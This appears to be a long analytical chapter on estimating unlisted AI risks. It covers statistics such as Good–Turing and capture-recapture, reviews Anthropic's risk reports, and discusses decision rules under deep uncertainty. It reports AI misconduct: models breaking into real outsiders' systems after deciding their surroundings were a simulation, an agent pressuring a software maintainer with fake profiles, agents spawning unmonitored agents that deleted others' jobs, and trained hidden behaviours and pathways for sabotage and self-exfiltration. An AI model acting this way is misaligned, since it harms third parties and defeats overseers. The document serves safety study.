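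To measure how much an audit misses, researchers need to know which flaws are present. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted the flaws themselves. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests, and trained each into a language model in four ways. They also trained the resulting 56 models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator questioned each model up to a fixed limit and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

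With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to produce many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. The average across all tools was 22.2% on models trained by the method that made them hardest to audit. Audits of real models may succeed less often, because the investigator in these tests knew there was something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that behaviours trained in so directly may be easier to detect than those that emerge on their own. A real model might also recognise the audit and behave well.

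Repeating a search helps less than its average success rate would suggest, because different runs often miss the same behaviours. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, all 16 runs in a set would miss a given behaviour only about once in 1,100 times. Using conversation alone, the investigator recognised a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in one set of 16 runs it identified a bias against AI regulation only once. With the prompt-writing tool, it found that bias in 15 of 16 runs.

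A different kind of search can therefore be more useful than repeating the same one. When the investigator could also read summaries of Petri's conversations, it recognised a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it recognised the concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. It had begun to follow Petri's leads and asked far fewer questions of its own. A company that gives its second review team the first team's findings risks narrowing the second team's search in the same way.

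### The Good–Turing estimate

A company can also use the failures it has found to estimate how many it has missed. Suppose it has sorted 200 recorded failures of its coding agent into types, and 12 of those types have occurred exactly once. It can use these counts to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a type it has never seen.

Imagine shuffling the 200 records and setting the last one aside. It would have been a new type on arrival if none of the other 199 records shared its type. That is true of exactly 12 records, so the chance is

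12/200 = 6%.

Failure number 201 is in almost the same position, so its chance of being a new type is also about 6%.

The algebra confirms this. Let pᵢ be the probability that a failure is of type i. In n failures, type i occurs exactly once with probability n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), because any of the n failures could be the one. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types seen once, and dividing by n gives

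expected number seen once / n = sum over all types of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1).

Each term on the right is the chance that the nth failure is of type i and none of the n − 1 earlier failures was. The sum is therefore the chance that the nth failure is of a new type. This result does not require knowing how many types exist or how common they are.

This is the Good–Turing estimate. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing from their time breaking codes at Bletchley Park. The estimate uses data to put a figure on "something not on the list", which the catch-all hypothesis did not do.

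The figure is approximate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a limit on the error that holds for any mix of types. For 200 records, that limit is about 36 percentage points at 95% confidence. Errors are usually much smaller, but a company should not treat 6% as meaningfully different from 4% or 8%.

Nor does 6% reveal how many types are missing, since one fairly common type or a hundred rare ones could account for it. Ecologists, who face the same question about species, use a formula by Anne Chao. If 12 types have occurred once and 6 have occurred twice, the estimated number of unseen types is

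12² / (2 × 6) = 12.

*Knowing when to stop* (2025), which applies the formula to catalogues of chant, notes that the formula gives a lower bound. The company should therefore expect at least 12 more hazards.

### Böhme's species of software behaviour

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought these methods from ecology to software testing. He used a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to other software to try to make it crash. He treated each input as a caught animal, and the path it takes through the code as the animal's species.

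In one example, the fuzzer tested a widely used program for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was

447/63,600,000 ≈ 7 in a million.

After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained, and the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. No input had caused a crash, and any future crash would have to be on a new path, so the chance that the next input would cause a crash was at most the same. Without this estimate, a tester would know only that a day of testing had found no crashes.

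Böhme notes that such figures hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. They do not cover files that an attacker constructs in some other way.

Later work found that the standard estimates of residual risk can be too high or too low. Many fuzzers adapt during the search by concentrating on inputs similar to those that triggered new program behaviour, so the chance of finding a particular fault rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) showed in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates are substantially too low for such fuzzers. A tester who relies on these estimates might stop when she should have continued many times longer.

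This matters for AI because good red-teamers adapt too. *CART* (2026) describes a system that chooses each test based on earlier ones. It reports that the system found more failures than replaying a fixed set of tests did, but warns that its results do not estimate failure rates in real use. As a team gets better at pursuing weaknesses, its records look less like the random sample that Good–Turing requires.

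The estimate can also be too high, because discoveries come in clusters. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth test enters a rarely used region and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code. That leaves 1,021 pieces reached exactly once, and the formula divides 1,021 by 100 tests to give a "probability" of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reached such a piece. There are only three, so the estimate becomes 3%. A company could likewise count the tasks in which the agent made a kind of mistake seen only once, instead of counting the mistakes separately, since one disastrous task may produce a dozen new kinds.

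### Two review teams

Good–Turing requires repeated failures. For a list of hazards on paper, a company can ask two teams to search separately and compare their lists. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark animals, release them and count how many turn up in a second catch.

Suppose team A finds 20 hazards, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team B found half of the hazards that team A had found. If the teams worked independently, team B probably found about half of all the hazards there are, so the total is about

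20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five still to find. Douglas Chapman's corrected formula for small numbers gives a total of 29.5. Software engineers have estimated remaining defects in this way since the early 1990s. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) reports that the pioneers applied it to 13 review sessions for which nobody knew the true number of defects. Two reviewers are also fewer than the minimum of four that *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives for suitable estimates.

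The calculation can fail badly when some hazards are harder to see than others. Suppose there are 40 hazards, 20 obvious and 20 obscure, and each team has a 90% chance of finding an obvious one and a 10% chance of finding an obscure one. On average each team finds 20 hazards, and 16.4 are on both lists. The estimated total is

20 × 20 / 16.4 ≈ 24.4.

The teams have found 23.6 hazards between them, and 16.4 are left, nearly all of them obscure. The teams worked independently but agreed because they found the same easy hazards, and their agreement makes it seem that less than one is left.

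Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents whose true number of actions was known. He replayed recorded sessions while the software that carried the logs crashed and restarted, then estimated how many actions the agents had taken. With two logs that lost records in the same crashes, the 95% range contained the true number in only 10 of 277 usable runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. When he added a different kind of evidence, the final state of the systems the agents had acted on, the range contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs.

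Theodoro also found that an estimate alone can't show that it has failed, so a reviewer has to judge from the search's design whether both sources could miss the same things. Two teams of AI researchers with similar training resemble the two logs. A team of AI researchers and a team of, say, accident investigators would be a better pair, although no formula can confirm that they differ enough.

The people comparing the lists can also make mistakes. If they wrongly match three more of team B's 15 hazards to hazards on team A's list, the overlap rises from 10 to 13. The estimated total falls to 23, and the teams appear to have found 22 of them, so only one hazard seems to remain unfound instead of five.

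### What the counts leave out

None of these estimates accounts for how harmful the failures are. Suppose the coding agent fails 200 times a year. At 6%, about 12 of next year's failures will be of types missing from today's list. If the developer in the running example had this record, each of those 12 failures could have at most a 1 in 120,000 chance of being catastrophic to keep their combined yearly risk within 1 in 10,000. Risk at that limit would use up the whole allowance, leaving nothing for the three listed pathways.

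The estimates also depend on how narrowly people define each type. If the company merged similar types until only three had occurred exactly once, the estimate would fall from 6% to 1.5% without any change in the agent. A developer that wants to look thorough has a reason to define types broadly, so it should settle the definitions before counting.

Finally, as with any record of past use, the company can learn little from the 200 failures about how the agent will behave once it has something new, such as access to the payment system. Even when nothing changes, ecologists usually advise against predicting discoveries beyond twice the size of the sample, as Böhme mentions. The company can therefore use the 200 failures to predict something about the next 200, but very little about the next million.

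### When a search finds nothing new

Suppose the company stops changing its list of failure types, and the next 200 failures all fit it. By the rule of three, the company can say with 95% confidence that at most 1.5% of failures are of unlisted types. This bound is useful for deciding how many engineers to keep on call, but it is much too weak to support the 1-in-10,000 claim, and it applies only to failures that someone noticed.

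An audit that finds nothing is worth as much as its chance of finding something that is there. Say a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a hidden behaviour, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds such behaviours 58% of the time, as the best tool in AuditBench did, an empty result lowers the 20% to

0.2 × 0.42 / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) ≈ 9.5%.

At the 22.2% success rate for the hardest models, it lowers the 20% only to about 16%.

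A developer can measure how often its auditors find flaws by planting some, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and it should report that rate beside any audit that finds no flaws. But a developer can only plant flaws that someone has thought of, so the measured rate probably overstates how often auditors would find flaws that nobody has thought of.

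## How AI developers' risk reports treat dangers they do not list

A developer that publishes a risk assessment has to decide what to write about dangers it may have missed. Anthropic's risk reports are a good example because they are among the published documents closest to full safety cases. Outside reviewers have examined them, and Anthropic has since disclosed several things it had overlooked.

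### From nine pathways to eight

Anthropic (2025) began with a pilot report on sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4. Sabotage risk is the risk that a misaligned model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's Samuel Bowman writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the analysis took six months, required information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report with nine representative pathways.

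Anthropic supported its conclusion partly by arguing that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, probably had no consistent dangerous goals, and could not carry out elaborate sabotage without getting caught. These general claims count against any pathway to harm that requires such abilities or goals, including unlisted ones. But Anthropic did not find the claims "sufficient on their own", so it also examined the most salient pathways one by one. For pathways it did not list, Anthropic therefore offered only the general claims, which it had found insufficient.

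Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report put the risk at "very low, but not completely negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic examined eight pathways, which fall into pairs:

- A model could put too little effort into safety research in general, or undermine a particular piece of it.
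- It could plant hidden weaknesses in code, or poison training data, to help a future misaligned model.
- It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running unauthorised inside it.
- It could sabotage research at another AI developer, or decisions in a major government.

The pilot had also counted harm to Anthropic itself, such as a leak of its secrets, because Anthropic believes its work makes catastrophe less likely. The February list has no such pathway. A section headed "Other pathways" follows the eight listed pathways and takes up about one page of a 45-page chapter. Anthropic again rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

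The February report covers what Anthropic calls "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". That scope is reasonable for a report, but Anthropic also concludes from the low ratings of these risks that its development of AI so far passes a "societal cost-benefit test". Such a test depends on the total risk, so the ratings support the conclusion only if unlisted risks add little to the total.

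METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the rating for Claude Opus 4.6, the February report's main subject. METR found some of the supporting claims weak and relied partly on the absence of major incidents in the model's first weeks of public use. Unlike a list of pathways, such a record would also reveal an unlisted pathway if it quickly led to visible harm. It is much weaker evidence about slow pathways, because a model that had hidden a weakness in some code or spoiled a safety experiment would have had the same clean record after a few weeks.

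In April 2026 Anthropic assessed a more capable model in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) and rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Three days later it corrected some paragraphs about future risk, explaining that they applied only to failures similar to those it had already found in that model, and "not all future alignment risks". A reader of the first version could easily have thought those paragraphs covered all failures.

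### How the August report divides the risk

The next full report, published on 14 August 2026, runs to 186 pages. It covers the period up to 15 July and concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic now divided the expected harm from misalignment into three terms:

expected harm = harm by the eight listed pathways + harm by unlisted pathways + harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose.

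The developer in the running example left out the second term. Writing it down is an improvement, because a reviewer can now ask what supports the value Anthropic gives it.

Anthropic splits the first term again, according to whether the misalignment is already known and how widely it shows itself. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, while context-dependent misalignment appears only under particular conditions. For each kind, the expected harm is

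probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful Anthropic thinks it is | Whether Anthropic expects safeguards to prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

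Anthropic does not put numbers in the formula, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has an unknown context-dependent flaw. If nobody intervened, the flaw would have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and safeguards fail to stop it one time in 20. The risk is then

0.1 × 0.01 × 1/20 = 1 in 20,000 per year.

If the same flaw led to harm by a route that no safeguard was designed for, the last factor could be close to 1, and the risk close to 1 in 1,000.

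In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the August report claim by claim. He calls these divisions accounting identities, which are true by definition and useful only if somebody can measure the parts. Like the branches of an event tree, they cover every case but don't help analysts find a hazard they forgot, such as a flood. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is the milder kind, since the trigger might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

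Much of the argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses this term for the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving evidence. If a model can't do that, finding no evidence of a plot is good evidence that there is no plot. Anthropic accepts that if Claim 1 were false, many of the other claims would fail with it, which would be a common-cause failure in an engineered system.

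Part of the evidence for Claim 1 comes from the reasoning that models write out before they act. Developers try not to reward or penalise this reasoning in training, since a model might learn to write what graders like to read. Anthropic disclosed that the reasoning had leaked into the grading in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. More than once, Anthropic believed it had removed almost every source of leakage and then found another. More sources will probably turn up, though nobody can say where.

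The August report also defines its subject more narrowly. In February, Anthropic's definition of sabotage included damage a model caused "inadvertently". The August definition of misalignment leaves out honest mistakes, and Mowshowitz objects that much of the real trouble in 2026 was incidental. In one case Anthropic disclosed, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and it started other agents that had access to very sensitive resources and that nobody was monitoring. Staff noticed them because they deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. A new definition can remove a hazard from a risk model even if nobody has decided that the hazard is unimportant.

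### The argument of Claim 7

Anthropic defends its value for the unlisted pathways in Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient". The discussion takes up about two pages, compared with about twelve for Claim 3. In outline, the argument is:

1. Anthropic has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of.
2. For each of the eight, either the harm is unlikely, or Anthropic would probably notice and stop it in time.
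3. So the risk from misalignment by any other pathway is low as well.

The first premise describes a search, and it could be true even if the search missed something important, as happened when chemists approved refrigerants in 1930. The second premise covers only the listed pathways, and Anthropic argues for it at length elsewhere in the report. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without a further assumption.

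One sufficient assumption is that the eight pathways contain nearly all the danger. A thorough search can't establish this by itself. Anthropic would also need to estimate how often such searches miss a pathway, for example by having separate teams draw up lists and comparing them.

A more promising possibility is that unlisted pathways resemble the listed ones closely enough for the same facts to rule them out. If Claim 1 is true, it rules out any pathway that requires a model to deceive its overseers for months, including pathways nobody has described. But Claim 7 is then only as strong as Claim 1 and does not cover harm that requires no concealment.

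Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7. He considers the list of eight dangers useful and even necessary, but does not think that ruling them out rules out everything else. He draws a comparison with a "held out test set", the examples that machine learning developers never train on because a model can do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones. Anthropic prepared for the eight dangers it listed, so how well it handles them is poor evidence of how it would handle a ninth that it had not prepared for.

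Anthropic could reply that many of its safeguards are general. Logging and access restrictions work against dangers that their designers never imagined, and its monitors check for broad warning signs, such as deceiving the user, as well as for steps along the eight pathways. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Mowshowitz would also have the monitors flag anything they can't interpret, which seems right because an unlisted danger would probably first appear that way.

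The comparison suggests a test in which Anthropic would keep its safeguards unchanged, ask outsiders to write new pathways, and count how many the safeguards would stop. If outsiders wrote eight and the safeguards stopped them all, the share of such pathways that would get through could still be as high as 31%, using the exact form of the rule of three at 95% confidence. Stopping all eight would therefore not show that the share is very low, though a single failure would be informative.

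METR's review of the misalignment chapter appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

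Reviewers who see only a report can check whether its conclusions follow and can think of pathways its writers missed, but they can't easily discover that the company has a system the writers forgot. Two omissions that came to light in the summer of 2026 were of this kind.

### The missing filters

Anthropic runs filters, called classifiers, that block conversations about making biological weapons. In February it described how it tested them, searched for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), and vetted users it exempted from the filters. It rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible".

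Anthropic's February report did not consider the platforms on which outside contractors gave feedback on the models' answers. That traffic was labelled as internal use, so the biological filters did not run on it. Roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models through these platforms. The gap lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the August report, Anthropic corrected its February rating to "low".

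Anthropic's list of hazards included biological weapons and people who get past the filters, but it omitted contractors' unfiltered access to the models. Testing the filters harder could not have revealed this gap, because every such test sends a prompt through them. A stronger filter would have reduced the estimated risk without changing anything for the contractors. The person most likely to find the gap would have been someone tracing every route by which people reached the models, as an STPA analyst does when drawing the control diagram.

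Mowshowitz thinks lists work better for weapons than for misalignment, because making a weapon involves a fairly fixed set of obstacles that experts can go through one at a time. He is probably right about the obstacles, but this omission concerned the company's own systems, which change whenever somebody adds a supplier or a label. Expertise in biology would not have helped to find it.

Anthropic's main worry is that the gap is a sign of other mistakes of the same kind. That inference is right, and it also applies to the leaked reasoning. The gap affected 133 million exchanges and still lasted almost a year, so smaller and newer ones could easily still be open.

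### Break-ins during safety tests

The other omission concerned Anthropic's tests of how well its models can hack. In these tests, models without the safeguards of the released versions attack simulated companies. In some tests, the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. In four cases, a Claude model broke into real systems belonging to outsiders.

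Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and disclosed three break-ins on 30 July. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts the scan had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which a first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer reading, and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

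That last result is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of the search. A method that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The search also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would miss kinds of harm that leave no such signs.

The delay in detecting the break-ins matters as much as the break-ins themselves. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident known at the time went undetected for about three months. The January case took about seven months to find. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic therefore learned of this hazard from a competitor's accident. It learned of the fourth case as a by-product of an outside review, and its own list of pathways played no part in either discovery.

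None of the eight pathways describes a model that attacks a real company because it mistakes the internet for a simulation. In one of the incidents, according to the same letter, Mythos 5 correctly recognised that its planned action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then convinced itself that they weren't. This is a problem for the defence of Claim 7 that relies on Claim 1, because a model without any covert capabilities can still do harm if nobody reads its transcripts in time. Mythos 5 did not hide its reasoning, which was in transcripts that Anthropic had not looked at.

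The hazard also extended beyond one supplier's mistake. The same evaluation partner had built all the tests in which Anthropic's four break-ins occurred, but an earlier letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office describes another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August. During one of the institute's own tests, an agent running on Mythos 5 reportedly tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake profiles to pressure its maintainer.

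Developers normally run dangerous-capability tests to gather evidence about risk, but here the tests themselves caused the harm. The first scan found three break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, so someone who had read a few thousand would probably have seen nothing wrong. The incidents were far from catastrophic, and they are weak evidence that a catastrophe is near. They are much better evidence that the list of dangers was incomplete, because they arose from a whole activity that the developer had not treated as dangerous.

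It is also unclear which category such an event belongs to. Anthropic told Congress that misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later withdrew that statement. If the cause was misconfiguration, the break-ins fall outside the report's chapter on misalignment, and no other chapter would cover them because cyberattacks are not among its main threat models.

### Why "very low" became "low"

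Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low" in its August report, up from "very low" in its February report. It attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents and the greater uncertainty they brought. It does not claim to have found a more dangerous pathway, and it says its arguments probably still support "very low".

This resembles the correction that Ord and colleagues proposed for doubt about an argument. In the running example, if an embarrassing surprise led the developer to raise the chance of a flawed argument from 5% to 10%, the total risk would rise from about 6 in 10,000 to

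0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00109,

or about 11 in 10,000, with no change to any listed pathway.

Raising the rating was reasonable, but the reports don't define the ratings well enough for anyone to check how large the increase was. Mowshowitz sees no strict boundary between "very low", "low" and "medium". He would not have accepted "very low" and is inclined towards "medium". He also points out that Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. If he is right, the overall rating would have had to be at least "low" even without the incidents.

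A verbal description of risk can cover a very wide range of probabilities. In the August report, Anthropic gives figures for one threat, a well-resourced group that develops a new biological weapon far worse than COVID-19. It puts the chance that a given group makes the attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplied together, these figures give a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group per decade. Ten such groups would raise the risk to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range that matches Anthropic's estimates for the whole threat.

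Per year, that is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. The lower end is well within the claimed 1 in 10,000, but the upper end is 20 times higher than the claim. Mowshowitz thinks even the upper end is too low. He suspects that a large state would be much more than 10% likely to try if it believed it could succeed, and he considers the figure for accidental release implausible given the history of such accidents.

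### A survey of 16 people

The February report had a separate chapter on the risk that AI systems will automate research and speed up technology faster than society can cope with. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" as well. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff about what the model could do.

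METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had found that people's estimates on such questions are badly calibrated. The answer options were also too coarse. An option such as "under 50%" would cover both someone who thinks the chance is 40% and someone who thinks it is 1 in 10,000, but only the second estimate supports calling the risk "very low". Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

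The sample is also small. Even if all 16 had answered no, up to 17% of a larger staff might have answered yes, by the exact form of the rule of three at 95% confidence. That figure would limit the share of colleagues who disagree, not the chance that those colleagues are right.

METR also found that Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully automate research but had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a field of research.

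Partial acceleration, which February's argument had left out, soon became the main question. In the August report, Anthropic treated a doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused by AI's own contribution, as an early warning, and judged that its models had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold by 15 July.

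The evidence had improved by the August report. Anthropic gave its models research problems that its staff had already solved, and counted how often the models identified the underlying cause. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. A score like this can give warning in a way that an informal poll can't, though the 85% figure is itself a judgement.

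### Other developers

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5, which the RobotCorp team used as its starting point, is instead based on the argument that the model is incapable of scheming, so it covers every pathway to harm that requires scheming, including those it does not list. Anthropic's Claim 1 has a similar role within a larger argument.

Arguing that a model is unable to scheme supports a narrower conclusion. It doesn't rule out harm from people who misuse the model, or from a model that breaks into a company believing it is taking a test. The argument also stops holding as models improve, and Bowman reports that current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them. Anthropic's approach can still hold as models improve because it also counts safeguards, but it needs many more claims, so it has more places where something can be missing.

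A reviewer who works with several companies can partly compensate for what each of them overlooks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve its publication, but METR warns that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. An assessor with access to all four companies could warn the others about a hazard found at one before it caused an accident, whereas in July Anthropic had to wait for OpenAI's public disclosure.

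### Whether safety frameworks assume too much

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, objects to the approach as a whole, arguing that developers' safety frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. A safety framework is a company's policy on which model abilities it considers dangerous and what precautions it will take when a model has them. Anthropic publishes its risk reports under one.

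One objection to these frameworks is that they let a developer keep building more capable models as long as no test result crosses a threshold. That is safe only if the thresholds cover the abilities that matter, the tests reveal those abilities in time, the planned precautions work, and the company follows its own rules. A developer that was 90% sure of each condition, and treated them as independent, would be only about 66% sure of all four. Few people would accept 66% confidence that a bridge was safe, and the possible loss from advanced AI is far greater.

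Events in 2026 support parts of this criticism. Months after a possible threshold crossing, METR and Anthropic still could not agree on whether it had happened. Anthropic also revised two thresholds in its August report. The new threshold for novel biological weapons depends only on whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts, and Mowshowitz worries that this leaves out other ways a model could help. He expects companies to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but would like them to honour it anyway, because a commitment is of little use if the company drops it under pressure.

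But a framework implies great confidence only if the developer promises to stop when it lacks that confidence. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance that the risk is low. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Under the newer policy, Anthropic can be unsure about unlisted dangers and still continue if it believes that the benefits outweigh the risks and that other developers would go ahead regardless. This weakens MIRI's charge of overconfidence, but it also makes the reports less like safety cases, because a company can pass its own test of whether benefits outweigh risks with a system that isn't acceptably safe.

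## Deciding when the probability of catastrophe is unknown

A developer that goes ahead whenever it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks needs a way to weigh a risk it cannot quantify. In this situation, called deep uncertainty, the evidence does not determine a single probability distribution, or even a single list of possible outcomes. Decision theorists have proposed several decision rules for such cases, and these rules can lead to different choices.

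Suppose the developer in the running example has three options. The payoffs are invented and are in a single unit, into which the developer has somehow converted lives and other harms.

- Deploying the model to everyone gains 100, but a catastrophe would cost 500,000.
- A staged release gains 40, and its limits on access cap the loss from a catastrophe at 10,000.
- Waiting gains 0 and costs nothing.

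The developer keeps the gain even if a catastrophe follows, so deploying yields either 100 or −499,900, and a staged release yields either 40 or −9,960. Both kinds of release are given the same chance of catastrophe to keep the arithmetic simple.

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. At the modelled risk of 1 in 10,000, the values are:

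- deploying: 100 − 1/10,000 × 500,000 = 50
- staged release: 40 − 1/10,000 × 10,000 = 39
- waiting: 0

The developer should therefore deploy. But deploying is better than a staged release only if the risk is below 60/490,000, or about 1.2 in 10,000, so the decision would change if the risk estimate were too low by a quarter.

### Rules that do without estimates

Under the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s, a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst outcomes are −499,900, −9,960 and 0, so the developer waits.

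Minimax regret, a rule associated with the statistician Leonard Savage, compares options by their regret, which is the gap between an option's outcome and the best outcome available in the same circumstances. Using the same information as before, the developer picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is again to wait.

| Option | Regret without a catastrophe | Regret with a catastrophe | Largest regret |
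|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 499,900 | 499,900 |
| Staged release | 60 | 9,960 | 9,960 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The Hurwicz rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. The developer would have to put more than 99.98% of the weight on the best outcome for deploying to score higher than waiting. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats every possibility as equally likely, which here means a 50% chance of catastrophe. It also leads the developer to wait. But the 50% depends on dividing the future into just two possibilities. Someone who divided years without a catastrophe into nine kinds would get 10% without knowing anything more.

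Maximin's weakness is easiest to see when there is little to lose. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich (2007) imagines a choice between sealed envelopes. One contains either $201 or $202, and another contains $2, $10,234 or $4 million. A person following maximin takes the first because its worst outcome is $201 rather than $2. By the same rule, the developer would keep waiting even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion.

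### Reserving some probability for the worst case

A less extreme approach is to trust the modelled probabilities for the most part and reserve a small share for the possibility that they are wrong. Statisticians call this a contamination model. If ε is the reserved share, and all of it falls on an option's worst outcome, the option's value is

(1 − ε) × modelled expected value + ε × worst outcome.

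Suppose ε is 1 in 1,000, a modest allowance for a flaw in the developer's argument. Then the values are:

- deploying: 0.999 × 50 + 0.001 × (−499,900) = 49.95 − 499.9 ≈ −450
- staged release: 0.999 × 39 + 0.001 × (−9,960) = 38.96 − 9.96 = 29
- waiting: 0

The staged release now wins. To find where the ranking changes, set the first two values equal:

50 − 499,950ε = 39 − 9,999ε, so ε = 11/489,951 ≈ 2 in 100,000.

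Under this rule, the developer deploys fully if ε, its doubt about the safety argument, is below 2 in 100,000. Above that it prefers a staged release, until ε reaches about 4 in 1,000 and waiting becomes the best option. Hardly anyone could claim to have so little doubt about a safety argument for a new AI model that full deployment would be justified, so the rule makes full deployment almost impossible to defend.

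That conclusion depends on assigning the entire reserved share to catastrophe. A developer could reply that most flaws in a safety argument don't lead to catastrophe. If only 1% of the reserved share fell on catastrophe and the rest on an ordinary year, deploying would be worth about 45 and a staged release about 39. With ε at 1 in 1,000, the ranking changes when about 2.3% of the share falls on catastrophe, so the choice again depends on how likely a flaw is to lead to catastrophe.

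The contamination model is a special case of a more general rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler described in 1989 in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. A person following this rule holds a set of probability distributions instead of one. She calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set and picks the option whose lowest result is highest. The rule reduces to ordinary expected utility if the set contains a single distribution, and to maximin if it contains every possible distribution.

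One rule is to value a bet at its lowest expected payoff across all the probabilities considered possible. This explains a common preference that expected utility does not. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. If the prize is $100, the first bet is worth $50 on average. Someone who follows the rule and considers every mix possible values the second at $0, because the urn might contain no balls of the winning colour.

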